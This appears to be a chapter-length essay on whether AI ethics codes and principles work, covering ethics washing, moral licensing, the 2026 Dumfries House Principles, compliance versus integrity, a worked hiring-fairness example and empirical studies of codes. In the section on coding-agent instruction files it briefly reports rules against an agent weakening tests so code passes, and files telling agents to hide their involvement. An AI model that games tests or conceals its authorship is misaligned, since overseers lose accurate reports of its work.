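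A company can also choose principles that suit what it already does. Luciano Floridi called this "ethics shopping" in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019). A survey from the same year counted 84 sets of AI guidelines, so companies had many to choose from. A company whose system is accurate but impossible to explain could adopt a set that stresses accuracy and contains little about explanation. Floridi's remedy is a shared public standard against which everyone can compare a company's conduct.

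He described four other risks:

- **Ethics bluewashing:** making misleading ethical claims, or taking superficial measures, in order to look better than one is. This is close to ethics washing.
- **Ethics lobbying:** using ethics to delay, weaken or avoid a law that is needed.
- **Ethics dumping:** doing research abroad that would be unacceptable at home, and then bringing the results back.
- **Ethics shirking:** doing less ethical work wherever it seems to bring a smaller return, for example in countries whose press pays little attention.

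A company can engage in dumping or shirking without saying anything insincere. It could follow its code carefully in Europe and neglect it elsewhere, and a critic who looked only for false claims would miss this.

### Whether voicing a scruple makes it easier to go on

Boddington raises the possibility that ethical talk also eases the consciences of the people doing the talking. She illustrates this with the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. In one well-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers went to the top of the scale, and many volunteers objected aloud while continuing. Objecting may have helped them go on by letting them feel that they had behaved decently. Milgram wrote in *Obedience to Authority* (1974)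 that dissent could relieve a person's strain without leading to disobedience. A company that publishes its worries about a technology while building it might get similar relief.

Milgram did not compare people who were free to protest with people who were not, so his results cannot show that protesting made anyone more obedient. Matthew Hollander, a sociologist who analysed recordings of the sessions, reported in 2015 that almost all the volunteers who eventually refused had said that they could not or would not go on, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who obeyed to the end. The difference is partly true by definition, since refusing usually involves saying no, but it suggests that the kind of protest matters. A company that declares its concern about a risk has not ruled anything out, but if it names a kind of model that it will not release, outsiders can check whether it keeps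 its word.

People feel freer to behave badly after doing or saying something good, a general effect that psychologists call moral licensing. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported in 2001 that people were more willing to favour a man for a job if they had just been given a chance to reject sexist statements.

Later work has made the licensing effect look smaller. Irene Blanken and colleagues averaged 91 studies in 2015 and found a fairly small effect of about 0.31 standard deviations. They had earlier failed three times to reproduce a well-known licensing experiment. In 2019 Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and got estimates from about zero to 0.18. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), by Amanda Rotella and colleagues, covered 111 experiments and found an effect of 0.61 when someone else had observed the good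 deed, but only 0.14 when nobody had. If that is right, licensing depends mainly on reputation, and it may be stronger for a published code because the code is a very visible good deed.

Nearly all these experiments tested individuals. John List and Fatemeh Momeni came closer to a company's situation by hiring more than 3,000 people for a short job and telling some of them about the employer's charitable giving. About 24 per cent more workers shirked when they had been told. But the experiment concerned donations, so it doesn't show that a code of ethics has the same effect on AI developers.

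### Robots and the memory of GM crops

An early British code was written partly out of a declared concern about public opinion. In September 2010 two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, brought together specialists in robotics, law, the social sciences and the arts. They hoped to avoid a backlash against robotics like the one against genetically modified (GM) crops. In the late 1990s British supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food, and the EU approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004.

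The group published five Principles of Robotics in 2011:

1. Nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including the law on privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Designers should not use robots to deceive and exploit vulnerable users, who should be able to tell that a robot is a machine.
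5. It should be clear who is legally responsible for each robot.

The group also wrote seven messages to roboticists. It told them that bad practice hurts everyone in the field, that answering obvious public concerns helps research advance, and that they should contact journalists who publish mistaken accounts.

The group was open about its interest in reputation. Its principle on deception could reduce a manufacturer's sales, since a companion robot for lonely people may sell better if it seems to feel affection. The exception for national security suits manufacturers much better, because armed forces are the most likely customers for a robot that kills. No organisation had the job of checking compliance, and the participants offered the principles as a contribution to debate, not as fixed laws. The public has not reacted against robots as it did against GM crops, but few people are likely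 to have heard of the principles, so the principles are unlikely to be the reason.

The GM dispute also shows the risk of relying on reassurance. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, then conceded in March 1996 that the cattle disease BSE had probably infected people. Many of the same consumers soon heard that GM food was safe, and did not believe it.

### The Dumfries House Principles

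On 4 December 2026, the day after the White House published its timetable, the Ditchley Foundation released ten principles for AI at a reception in Buckingham Palace. The foundation is a British charity that organises discussions of international affairs. King Charles III had met AI leaders in September at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate. The guests included Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Constantin (2026), *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. The foundation developed the principles in confidential talks with participants over the autumn.

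The principles can be paraphrased as follows, in the order given in Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026):

1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Caution at the frontier of development is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility and should not go unaccountable.
5. Humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest.
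6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. AI's benefits and burdens should be shared fairly.
9. AI can and should create more opportunities for fulfilling work.
10. AI can and should improve education for young and disadvantaged people.

The list opens with praise for the technology, which places no duty on anyone. It is unclear who should carry out several of the duties that follow. Sharing the benefits fairly, for example, could be a task for the companies that sell AI or for the governments that tax them.

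Thesis9 cites a Politico report that each principle comes with "practical implications". Under the principle on human accountability, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education and security. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a stricter rule for some decisions, under which a human must decide whether to kill or convict people, or to deny them care or freedom.

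If people have only a right of appeal, a machine can decide first, and the person affected has to object, perhaps while ill or in custody. A rule that a human must decide avoids this, but a hospital could nominally comply by having one doctor approve hundreds of AI recommendations a day. Someone would have to decide how much time and information the doctor needs. The duties also fall mainly on the hospitals, courts and armies that use AI, and only indirectly on the developers who helped draft them. The rule would affect a developer much more directly if it supplied an army with weapons that choose their own targets.

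News reports differ on what the companies agreed to. Thesis9 calls them signatories, while The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes guidelines "developed with" them. The foundation's own statement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), supports Reuters' wording. It lists "participants from" Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors and mentions no signatures. Faisal adds that the five-page document has no list of signatories.

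Some of them did endorse the result in public. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, welcomed the principles and said developers are responsible for ensuring that "safety sets the pace of progress". Hassabis valued the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to the values people want to live by. He was more specific in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report, where he called for safety and security research to get ten times as much money and talent. Outsiders could compare that call with what his own company spends.

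No organisation monitors whether the companies follow the principles, and they face no penalty for ignoring them. The Ditchley Foundation says its aim is to offer values and limits for judging choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the text but said engineers now have to put it into practice, which includes making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

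Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also welcomed the principles, but told the BBC that companies cannot keep acting as if they alone decide what happens. According to Thesis9, he pointed to recent cyberattacks and to warnings that AI could soon undermine the encryption that protects online data. He also criticised governments for using incentives to attract AI companies while those companies warned of the dangers. Russell's objection is about who holds the power to decide, so better wording would not answer it.

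So far the principles look more like an open attempt to win trust than like ethics washing. The foundation says they aim to build trust in AI, and a king, not a company, convened the first meeting. The British government also hasn't treated them as a substitute for regulation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended the reception, and he separately wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek international limits on AI. A company could still use the principles for ethics washing by citing them to legislators as a reason to delay regulation while changing nothing it does.

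The confidential drafting makes such a judgment harder and fails Wagner's condition that an organisation show how it reaches its decisions. The King acknowledged robust debate and some disagreement, but the public doesn't know what the disagreement was about or whether anyone removed a stricter rule. Europeans learned about the missing red lines in the 2019 guidelines because Metzinger wrote about them in a newspaper.

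### The case against dismissing ethics

In her article in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warns against "ethics bashing", or treating all ethics as a public relations exercise because companies have used it as one. Critics who do this confuse moral philosophy with the ethics boards and principles that companies set up in its name. They also set ethics against politics, as if people had to choose between reasoning about what is right and organising to achieve it. Condemning ethics washing is itself an ethical judgment. Bietti defends ethics as a form of inquiry that people can use to compare policies, including a company's own proposals.

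Her argument defends moral reasoning better than it defends codes, because a critic could accept all of it and still think a particular company's principles worthless. Replacing ethics with law does not remove the problem either, as Salomé Viljoen argues in the same issue, because interest groups also fight over the content of laws and existing law helped create the technology industry's troubles.

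A more practical reply is that even an insincere promise gives critics something to hold a company to. Thesis9 imagines a company that welcomes the Dumfries House Principles and later removes any way to appeal to a human. Journalists and campaigners could then compare what the company said with what it did. Google employees similarly cited the company's motto, "Don't be evil", in a 2018 letter opposing its drone work for the military.

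The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 shows how critics can use a promise against the government that made it. The Soviet Union signed it mainly to gain acceptance of Europe's post-war borders, and in return accepted passages on human rights that were not legally binding. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to document breaches of those passages, and similar groups followed elsewhere in the Soviet bloc. Western governments raised the breaches at the review conferences the Act provided for. The promise did not stop the authorities from imprisoning Orlov and many others who relied on it, but it made the abuses much harder to deny.

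The Helsinki dissidents had a text that their government had signed and a series of meetings at which other governments would discuss it. Nobody signed the Dumfries House Principles, so if a campaigner quotes them to a company that only sent someone to the talks, the company may reply that it never agreed to them.

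## Compliance, and what following rules leaves out

Managers who intend to follow their company's code still have to decide what following it involves. They usually choose compliance-oriented ethics, in which ethics means following stated rules, with checks and sometimes penalties. On this view, an engineer who has followed every rule in the code has done all that ethics requires at work.

In *Managing for Organizational Integrity* (1994), Harvard Business School professor Lynn Sharp Paine contrasted a compliance strategy with its main alternative, an integrity strategy. A compliance strategy aims to prevent misconduct, above all lawbreaking. Lawyers usually design it, and it works by teaching employees the rules, limiting their discretion, auditing them and punishing offenders. An integrity strategy aims at responsible conduct more generally. Managers lead it, and they build the company's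 values into the way it plans, hires, pays and promotes. They keep the audits and penalties but don't rely on them alone. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI, describing integrity in development as doing what is morally right even when no law requires it.

One of Paine's cases was the American retailer Sears. When its revenue fell in the early 1990s, Sears gave the staff of its car repair centres commissions and a quota of brake jobs or shock absorbers to sell each shift. Customers and officials in more than 40 states accused the company of selling unnecessary repairs. Management had probably not meant to cheat anyone. A rule against unnecessary repairs would have left the quotas in place, and the staff would still have had a reason to break it. An AI company that forbids careless releases but pays its teams for meeting launch dates has the same problem.

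Companies can combine the two strategies. Weaver (2014) points out in *Encouraging ethics in organizations* that a company that appeals to shared values may still have to dismiss people who flout them. But if a programme consists only of rules and monitoring, employees may take it to mean "don't get caught".

### What rules do well

A written rule lets people know in advance what others expect of them, and it is easy to teach. A new engineer can learn in a morning never to put customers' records into test data, while good judgement about privacy may take years to develop.

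Outsiders can also check specific rules more easily than general ones. Weaver suggests this is partly why the American legal system favours compliance programmes, since courts, politicians and businesses all need something concrete to show others. In the strategy+business interview *Lynn Sharp Paine*, Paine explained that under American rules introduced in 1991, a convicted company might pay a lower fine if it already had a programme to prevent and detect misconduct.

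Junior staff gain the most from clear rules. An engineer whose manager tells her to skip a safety test can reply that the company's own code forbids it, which is easier than objecting on grounds of conscience alone. Rules also limit what the manager can punish her for. Roy Snell, writing for an association of compliance officers, argues that a company that relies heavily on values leaves its employees exposed, because many people who break the rules don't know they are doing anything wrong. The point is sound, though compliance officers have an interest in making it. A new analyst who has been told only to "respect people's data" may not realise that copying a customer list to a laptop could get him fired.

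### A hiring model and 1,000 applicants

Following a code becomes difficult when its principles conflict or its wording is too general to settle a case. An invented example shows both problems. A company's code lists fairness and privacy among its principles, and under privacy it discourages staff from collecting sensitive personal data. When 1,000 people apply for jobs, the company uses a model to shortlist 200 of them. It has never asked applicants about their ethnicity, so it knows that 20 per cent of all applicants were shortlisted but not whether the rate differed between ethnic groups.

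Suppose 800 of the applicants belong to the ethnic majority and 200 to a minority. Suppose also that a careful review by hand would find 210 of the majority applicants and 40 of the minority applicants qualified, and that everyone on each shortlist below is qualified.

| Shortlist of 200 | Majority applicants chosen | Minority applicants chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The model's choice | 180 (22.5% of applicants, 86% of the qualified) | 20 (10% of applicants, 50% of the qualified) |
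| Equal share of all applicants | 160 (20% of applicants, 76% of the qualified) | 40 (20% of applicants, 100% of the qualified) |
| Equal share of qualified applicants | 168 (21% of applicants, 80% of the qualified) | 32 (16% of applicants, 80% of the qualified) |

Without data on ethnicity, the company can't tell these three shortlists apart by counting. Fairness is a reason to collect the data, but privacy is a reason not to, and a code that only lists the two principles does not rank them. ACM's code tells professionals both to avoid discrimination and to collect only the minimum personal information necessary, and it states that it is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". One could argue that these duties don't conflict, because ethnicity data is necessary for testing the model even though it isn't necessary for choosing staff. That may be the best reading of the code, but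 the company has to work it out for itself.

The company could try to avoid the choice. *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (Treude, Baltes and Cheong, 2026) describes a public software project whose instructions for AI tools include a test for bias. The test checks whether outcomes differ for names such as John Smith, Lakshmi Patel and Ahmed Hassan when the qualifications are the same. The hiring company could run its model on made-up applications that differ only in the name, and would need no data about anyone's ethnicity. This would expose a model that reacts to names but miss one that marks down applicants from certain schools or neighbourhoods, since only the name changes. A voluntary questionnaire about ethnicity, kept apart from the applications, would intrude less than a compulsory one, but the results could mislead if minority applicants who fear discrimination leave it blank.

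If the company does collect the data, it finds that a majority applicant was more than twice as likely to get through. The word "fairness" is then of some use, because the model's choice is unfair by either of the other two standards in the table. But the company can't learn from the word which of them to adopt. Equal shares of all applicants would give the minority 40 places, and equal shares of qualified applicants would give it 32.

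People can defend either number in good faith. Someone who prefers 40 might argue that unequal schooling caused the gap in qualifications and the company should not pass the disadvantage on. Someone who prefers 32 might reply that two equally qualified people should have the same chance. Under a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's is a sign of possible discrimination. The shortlist with 32 minority applicants falls just below that threshold, because their selection rate of 16 per cent is about 76 per cent of the highest group's 21 per cent.

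A defender of compliance can point out that more specific rules would resolve some of the company's conflicts. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, provided that other data would not suffice and that they delete the sensitive data afterwards. That settles much of the conflict with privacy for a European provider. The four-fifths rule gives an American employer a number to check. But somebody had to weigh fairness against privacy to write the European rule, and to choose a measure of fairness to write the American one. Where no such rule exists, the company has to make these judgments itself, perhaps by deliberating with the people affected.

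### How people behave under rules

Even a specific rule may not fit a new situation. The University of Oxford project on codes for AI questions whether people can put ethics fully into words, let alone into instructions that suit everyone in an institution, and considers this least likely when a technology is changing how people relate to one another. For example, a company might have a rule, written for chatbots, that its systems must tell people they are talking to a machine. The rule is clear enough for customer service but gives much less guidance when an AI agent negotiates with another company's agent and a human reads the transcript a week later.

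A code that doesn't cover a situation can be revised, but professional societies revise slowly. The ACM took 26 years to replace its 1992 code. A company can move faster if its code sets a date for review and names someone to consult when no rule seems to fit. That person will have to use judgement, which goes beyond compliance.

Another objection is that people can obey a rule and still defeat its purpose. In an industrial dispute, staff who work to rule slow their employer down by following every regulation to the letter. Boddington fears that codes of ethics encourage a similar attitude, in which people do what the code says and no more. She gives the example of informed consent in medicine, which can become just a task that hospital staff call "consenting the patient". Researchers may also shop around for a lenient ethics board. The risk grows if managers use the code mainly to threaten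 people, who then learn to avoid attention.

Surgical checklists show that ticking boxes can help, but that the benefit can disappear. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that the death rate among surgical patients fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after eight hospitals in different countries introduced a safety checklist. When Ontario, Canada, made hospitals report whether they used such a checklist, they said they used it in nearly all operations. Yet David Urbach and colleagues found in 2014 that deaths at 101 of these hospitals had not fallen significantly. The Ontario study compared only a few months before and after the change, and death rates there were already low, which may partly explain the result. Another plausible explanation is that some teams filled in the form without having the conversations it was meant to prompt.

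Governments have a related problem putting their own rules into practice. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compared the standard anti-corruption regulations its members had adopted with those they had put into practice. It found an average gap of 17 percentage points and warned governments not to rely too heavily on making rules.

A code can also lead people to treat ethics as somebody else's job. The University of Oxford project warns against the attitude that a company can "do the ethics" and then get on with its work. Boddington sees a similar danger in appointing a "chief values officer". In the same interview with strategy+business, Paine recalled a chief executive who wanted to introduce the company's new values quickly, but without interfering with anything people were working on, which meant the values couldn't change how anybody worked.

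The project also gives a reason to name the people responsible. Otherwise, everyone in a large organisation may assume that someone else is dealing with a problem. An ethics officer can keep engineers involved by making them explain their choices, but filling in the forms for them reinforces the idea that ethics is not their concern.

Boddington's worry that limits shift in small steps applies to company rules as well as to society's. OpenAI's usage policies once banned "military and warfare" uses. In January 2024 the company removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a defence company, to improve defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Supporters of a strong military may think OpenAI corrected a rule that was too broad, while others may think it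 weakened a promise.

To guard against such drift, the University of Oxford project recommends that organisations hold open discussions and specifically invite sceptics. It also suggests using historians of technology, particularly where staff turnover is high and few people remember why a rule exists. The objection overlooks that changes to written rules are easier to detect. Outsiders noticed OpenAI's change because they could compare two versions of a text. A company's unwritten values can drift just as far without anyone being able to show when they changed.

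### Why principles work better in medicine

Supporters of using principles to guide AI developers can point to medicine, whose best-known ethical framework has four: respect for patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. By 2019, reviewers had noticed that many AI codes were converging on similar principles. But Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that principles work in medicine because of four conditions that AI development lacks.

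Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers in private companies have no such duty to the people their systems affect. In the hiring example, the developer's customer is the employer, and the 1,000 applicants are not clients of anyone. Mittelstadt thinks the lack of a common aim makes ethical decision-making competitive rather than cooperative.

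Medicine also has a long history of working out what a good doctor does. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, took a paternalistic approach that stressed doing good and avoiding harm to patients. Later versions became far more detailed and gave more weight to patients' autonomy, partly in response to scandals. AI developers come from many disciplines with different habits, and unlike doctors, who can often see the results of a treatment, they may never meet the people their decisions harm. For example, an engineer who chose the training data for a hiring model may never hear of the people it rejected.

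The third condition is a tested way of turning principles into practice. Doctors seldom reason directly from the four principles. They use hospital policies, precedents and the decisions of ethics committees, revised over decades. Mittelstadt adds that each step from a principle to a practical requirement needs its own justification. Everyone at the hiring company may agree on fairness, but that does not justify 32 places over 40. He calls fairness an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people can reasonably disagree about what it requires, so a hundred organisations that all endorse it may have agreed on little more than the word.

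Finally, malpractice law and licensing boards hold doctors to account, whereas AI developers need no licence.

The comparison may overstate medicine's ethical record a little. The four principles date from the 1970s, after doctors in the Tuskegee study had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades, so a long professional history did not prevent grave abuse. Some of the conditions have also changed since 2019, when Mittelstadt found no general law on AI. Europe now has one, but it mainly sets requirements for AI systems and their providers. It does not oblige a developer to put a job applicant's interests first, as a doctor must put a patient's, and time alone will not change that.

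Mittelstadt did not conclude that developers should abandon principles. He proposed binding and visible accountability, case studies of AI systems in real use, and licences for developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with police facial recognition. He also wanted AI ethicists to examine companies and their business models as well as individual engineers, and to treat lasting disagreement as normal instead of looking for a technical fix.

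### Are guidelines useless or unfinished?

Munn (2022) goes further in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, where he finds three faults in published AI principles and codes. They are meaningless, because a company can define a word like "fairness" or "sustainability" to suit a product it has already designed. They are isolated, because they reach developers whose education and workplaces largely ignore ethics. He cites a survey of more than 200 experienced women in Silicon Valley, 60 per cent of whom reported unwanted sexual advances, and doubts that such an industry will produce ethical AI by adopting a code for its products. Finally, they are toothless, because nobody is penalised for breaking them. He cites an experiment in which instructing software developers to consider the ACM code did not change their decisions.

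Munn considers the codes harmful as well as useless, since they use up money and expertise that could go to better projects. He recommends two alternatives. The broader one involves examining who holds power over AI and working with groups that companies rarely consult. In the narrower, more technical one, developers can test systems for accuracy, balance their training data, publish documents describing where the data came from, and submit to audits with real penalties.

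The philosopher Björn Lundgren replied in *In Defense of Ethical Guidelines* (2023) that Munn had picked weak examples and drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Most AI guidelines were only a few years old, and Lundgren thought their faults could be fixed. Where people disagree about privacy, for instance, a guideline can adopt the strictest plausible definition or build on existing data protection law.

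Lundgren even defends some vagueness. It can be mathematically impossible to satisfy every sensible measure of fairness, so a general word may be the right one for a principle. More detailed requirements should then make developers choose a measure, apply it and disclose it to outsiders. Lundgren cites guidelines with more than 70 such requirements. One is that developers should balance a system's performance against how well people can explain its decisions, with the advice that performance may matter more in health care, while policing needs explanations. In his view, a requirement is practical enough if a non-ethicist can tell whether a company has met it.

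He grants that guidelines can't enforce themselves, but thinks enforcement is a job for laws and standards. He also notes that many guidelines already include Munn's remedies. Of 84 documents in one survey, 73 include a call for transparency.

Lundgren's repair would improve the hiring company's code, because the company would have to announce whether it was aiming for 32 minority applicants or 40, and critics could then challenge the choice. But an applicant who needs work can't easily avoid employers whose measure she thinks unfair, and Lundgren concedes that disclosure helps less when the companies in a market are much alike. Some of the requirements he quotes are also easy to meet on paper. One asks companies to encourage a culture that "strongly promotes ethical behavior", and a manager could claim to have done that by putting up posters. Munn's complaint was about what companies do,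 and the 73 documents that call for transparency show only what their writers wanted.

His claim about wasted resources has less support. He gives no figures to show that the money spent on principles would otherwise have gone to audits. Auditors also need a standard, and one auditing scheme he recommends checks a developer's work against the organisation's own principles. If those principles are meaningless, the audit will be too, which is a reason to rewrite them rather than abandon them.

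### Principles turned into instructions for coding agents

*Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, October 2026) shows what happens to principles when working programmers turn them into rules. Many programmers now use AI agents to write and change code, and they keep files of standing instructions for the agents. The instructions are for machines, but the programmers choose which concerns to include. Gao and colleagues collected 40,079 such files from 8,893 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

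The researchers compared the files with Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles, which the government published in 2019. Two language models read each file section by section, and a file counted as relevant if either model found a statement that matched a principle. The researchers checked the models against 1,055 files that people had labelled. They estimated that about 85 per cent of the files the models selected were relevant, and that the models found about 89 per cent of the relevant files. They then studied 702 samples by hand to see what the instructions required.

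The models found relevant statements in 39.4 per cent of the files and 61.5 per cent of the projects.

| Australian principle | Share of files | Most common kind of instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a human's approval before acting |
| Transparency and explainability | 16.0% | Explain changes and their consequences |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords and other secrets from leaking |
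| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Avoid doing damage while working |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Make the software work in other languages and regions |
| Contestability | 1.2% | Let people challenge the agent's decisions |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Leave authorship to people |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Avoid overburdening the project's community |

Mittelstadt and Munn both complain that principles are too vague to act on. The programmers who wrote these files did produce specific rules. One file forbids an agent to weaken a test so that the code will pass it, and another limits agents to ten proposed changes a day per operator so that human reviewers can keep up. But in turning the principles into rules, the programmers lost much of each principle's meaning.

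In the Australian text, accountability means that people can identify who is responsible for a system and hold them to account for its outcomes, and that humans oversee the system. In the instruction files, it mostly meant that the agent had to ask permission. Of the 95 accountability samples, 60 per cent required a human to approve the agent's actions in advance, while only 16 per cent called for a human to review the finished work. A programmer can approve a change in a second without understanding it, and may feel in control while missing a serious fault.

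The instructions covered fairness even more narrowly. The Australian principle includes both inclusion and unfair discrimination, but none of the 93 fairness samples mentioned discrimination or bias. They dealt with translating menus, helping people who use screen readers and explaining jargon to beginners, which are all worthwhile. The name test that Treude and colleagues found shows that some programmers do write instructions about discrimination, though these seem to be rare.

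The programmers disagreed about whether to be honest about their use of AI. Fifteen of the transparency samples were about crediting AI for its contributions, and in six of them the programmers told the agent to leave no sign of its involvement.

The instructions mostly protected people close to the work. They mentioned programmers, maintainers or others in the project's community in 57 per cent of the samples, but mentioned the software's end users or society in only 20 per cent. This is partly because most of these projects have nothing to do with hiring or policing, so their developers had little reason to write about ethnic bias. A rule about running tests may be ordinary good engineering that happens to match a principle, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Public projects may also differ from the private ones in which companies build hiring models.

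The researchers did not test whether agents obey the instructions. Programmers can enforce some rules automatically, for example with a setting that stops an agent from reading a file of passwords. But only 1.4 per cent of the files with relevant statements were of the kinds that hold such settings, although the models may have missed rules written as code. Gao and colleagues recommend adding automatic limits where possible, and having people review the agent's work afterwards as well as approve it beforehand.

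## Whether codes change what people and companies do

### An experiment with the ACM code

Munn's charge that AI codes are toothless rests partly on one experiment with software developers. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 students and 105 professionals what they would do in 11 difficult situations at work. The students were taking a third-year course in software engineering and got extra credit for taking part. The professionals worked in the United States and had at least five years' experience.

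The researchers asked participants to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. The researchers then gave everyone several situations, and in each one participants chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Most of the situations came from questions that programmers had posted online. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to keep emissions within the legal limit only when the cars detected an official test.

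Among both students and professionals, the answers of those shown the code did not differ significantly from the answers of those not shown it in any of the 11 situations. Of the 49 professionals shown the code, 21 (43 per cent) were willing to write software that cheats a test, as were 21 of the 56 not shown it (38 per cent). About one professional in ten in each group would have taken company data home on a personal drive. The researchers tracked whether students had opened the background page, and the result stayed the same when the researchers left out two students who had barely looked at it. They did not track the professionals, so some of them may have skipped the code.

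Other writers have overstated the finding. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a study of AI developers, cites it as an argument that the code had no impact on practitioners' work. But McNamara and colleagues recorded what people said they would do, not what they did at work. The participants saw the text once, had no colleagues to consult and faced no penalty for a wrong answer. The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the ACM's text adds to a general appeal to ethics. That is probably less than it would add if nobody had mentioned ethics.

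The groups were also small. By a rough calculation, an experiment with about 50 professionals in each group can reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points or more on a question that divides people evenly. In the scenario about collecting users' data, 59 per cent of the professionals who had seen the code chose the more popular answer, compared with 46 per cent of those who had not. A 13-point difference would matter if it were real, but in groups this small it could easily be chance. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that more participants might have produced significant results.

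In the same experiment, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the questionnaire, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. Of the 44 who did not mention it, 12 had agreed. The researchers suggest that developers may decide better when they can connect a choice with the consequences of a similar one in the news. However, the students were not randomly assigned to these two groups, and those who follow such news may have been more careful to begin with.

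In NC State's press release *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), Murphy-Hill called it admirable for the ACM to keep its code up to date. He thought the open question was what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

### Later studies of developers

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a large group of AI developers. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several other studies to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. But much of the research on AI developers consists of interviews and surveys, which can describe how people work but cannot isolate the effect of a code. In one study the paper summarises, developers recognised transparency as a goal but did not formally pursue it. They sometimes expressed ethical concerns but had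 no clear way to act on them.

Codes may be part of the reason for this. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of software practitioners, cites earlier findings that frameworks such as the ACM's often lack guidance people can act on, which limits the frameworks' influence on daily decisions.

In *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development*, Akbar, Khan and colleagues (2025) looked for what encourages developers to build AI ethically. They drew 20 factors from about 150 articles, reports and other sources, then surveyed practitioners about them. Those ranked most critical included diverse teams, bodies that hold people accountable, and leaders who oversee ethics. The results are evidence of what people in the field believe would work, but the study did not test whether it does.

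### Business codes and honesty oaths

Researchers have studied ordinary business codes for much longer. In 2008 Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reviewed 79 studies of whether such codes are effective. About 35 per cent found that they are, and another 16 per cent found a weak positive relationship. A third found no significant relationship, and 14 per cent had mixed results. One found that a code could be counterproductive.

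A tally like this is crude because a small study that misses a real effect counts as much as a large one that finds it. The studies also used different definitions of codes and of effectiveness, and some asked employees whether they thought their company's code worked rather than observing what employees did. Still, the tally makes it hard to argue that codes always work or that they never do.

The most useful explanation for the mixed results comes from *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), a meta-analysis in which Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño pooled the results of 136 studies of unethical choices at work. The mere existence of a code had no detectable effect on unethical choices, but people made fewer of them where the employer enforced the code. The researchers suggested that codes had become so common that employees hardly noticed them.

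Most of these studies were not experiments, so enforcement may not explain the whole effect. A company that enforces its code may also hire more carefully or have more honest managers. But the distinction fits McNamara's result, because the developers in that experiment had a code without enforcement. Kish-Gephart and her colleagues also found, to their surprise, that several factors were better predictors of what people did than of what they said they intended to do. A questionnaire about intentions could therefore miss an influence on actual conduct.

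People can also respond to a text that nobody enforces, if it reaches them at the right moment. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States (*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, first released in 2024). Participants played a game in which they could keep more money by under-reporting their income for tax. Some took no oath, and the others took one of 21 oaths that 44 researchers had proposed and selected.

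Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased honest payment, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved tax evasion. The others had no significant effect. Neither experts nor ordinary people correctly predicted which oaths would work best, though the experts came closer.

This result is encouraging for codes because the participants had real money at stake and nobody punished them for lying. An improvement of 8.5 points would also have been far too small for McNamara and colleagues to detect. But an oath differs from a code of ethics in ways that probably help it. An oath is short, people actively agree to it, and in this experiment they took it just before the decision it concerned. A developer who read the company's principles during her first week may have forgotten them by the time she decides whether a model is ready for release.

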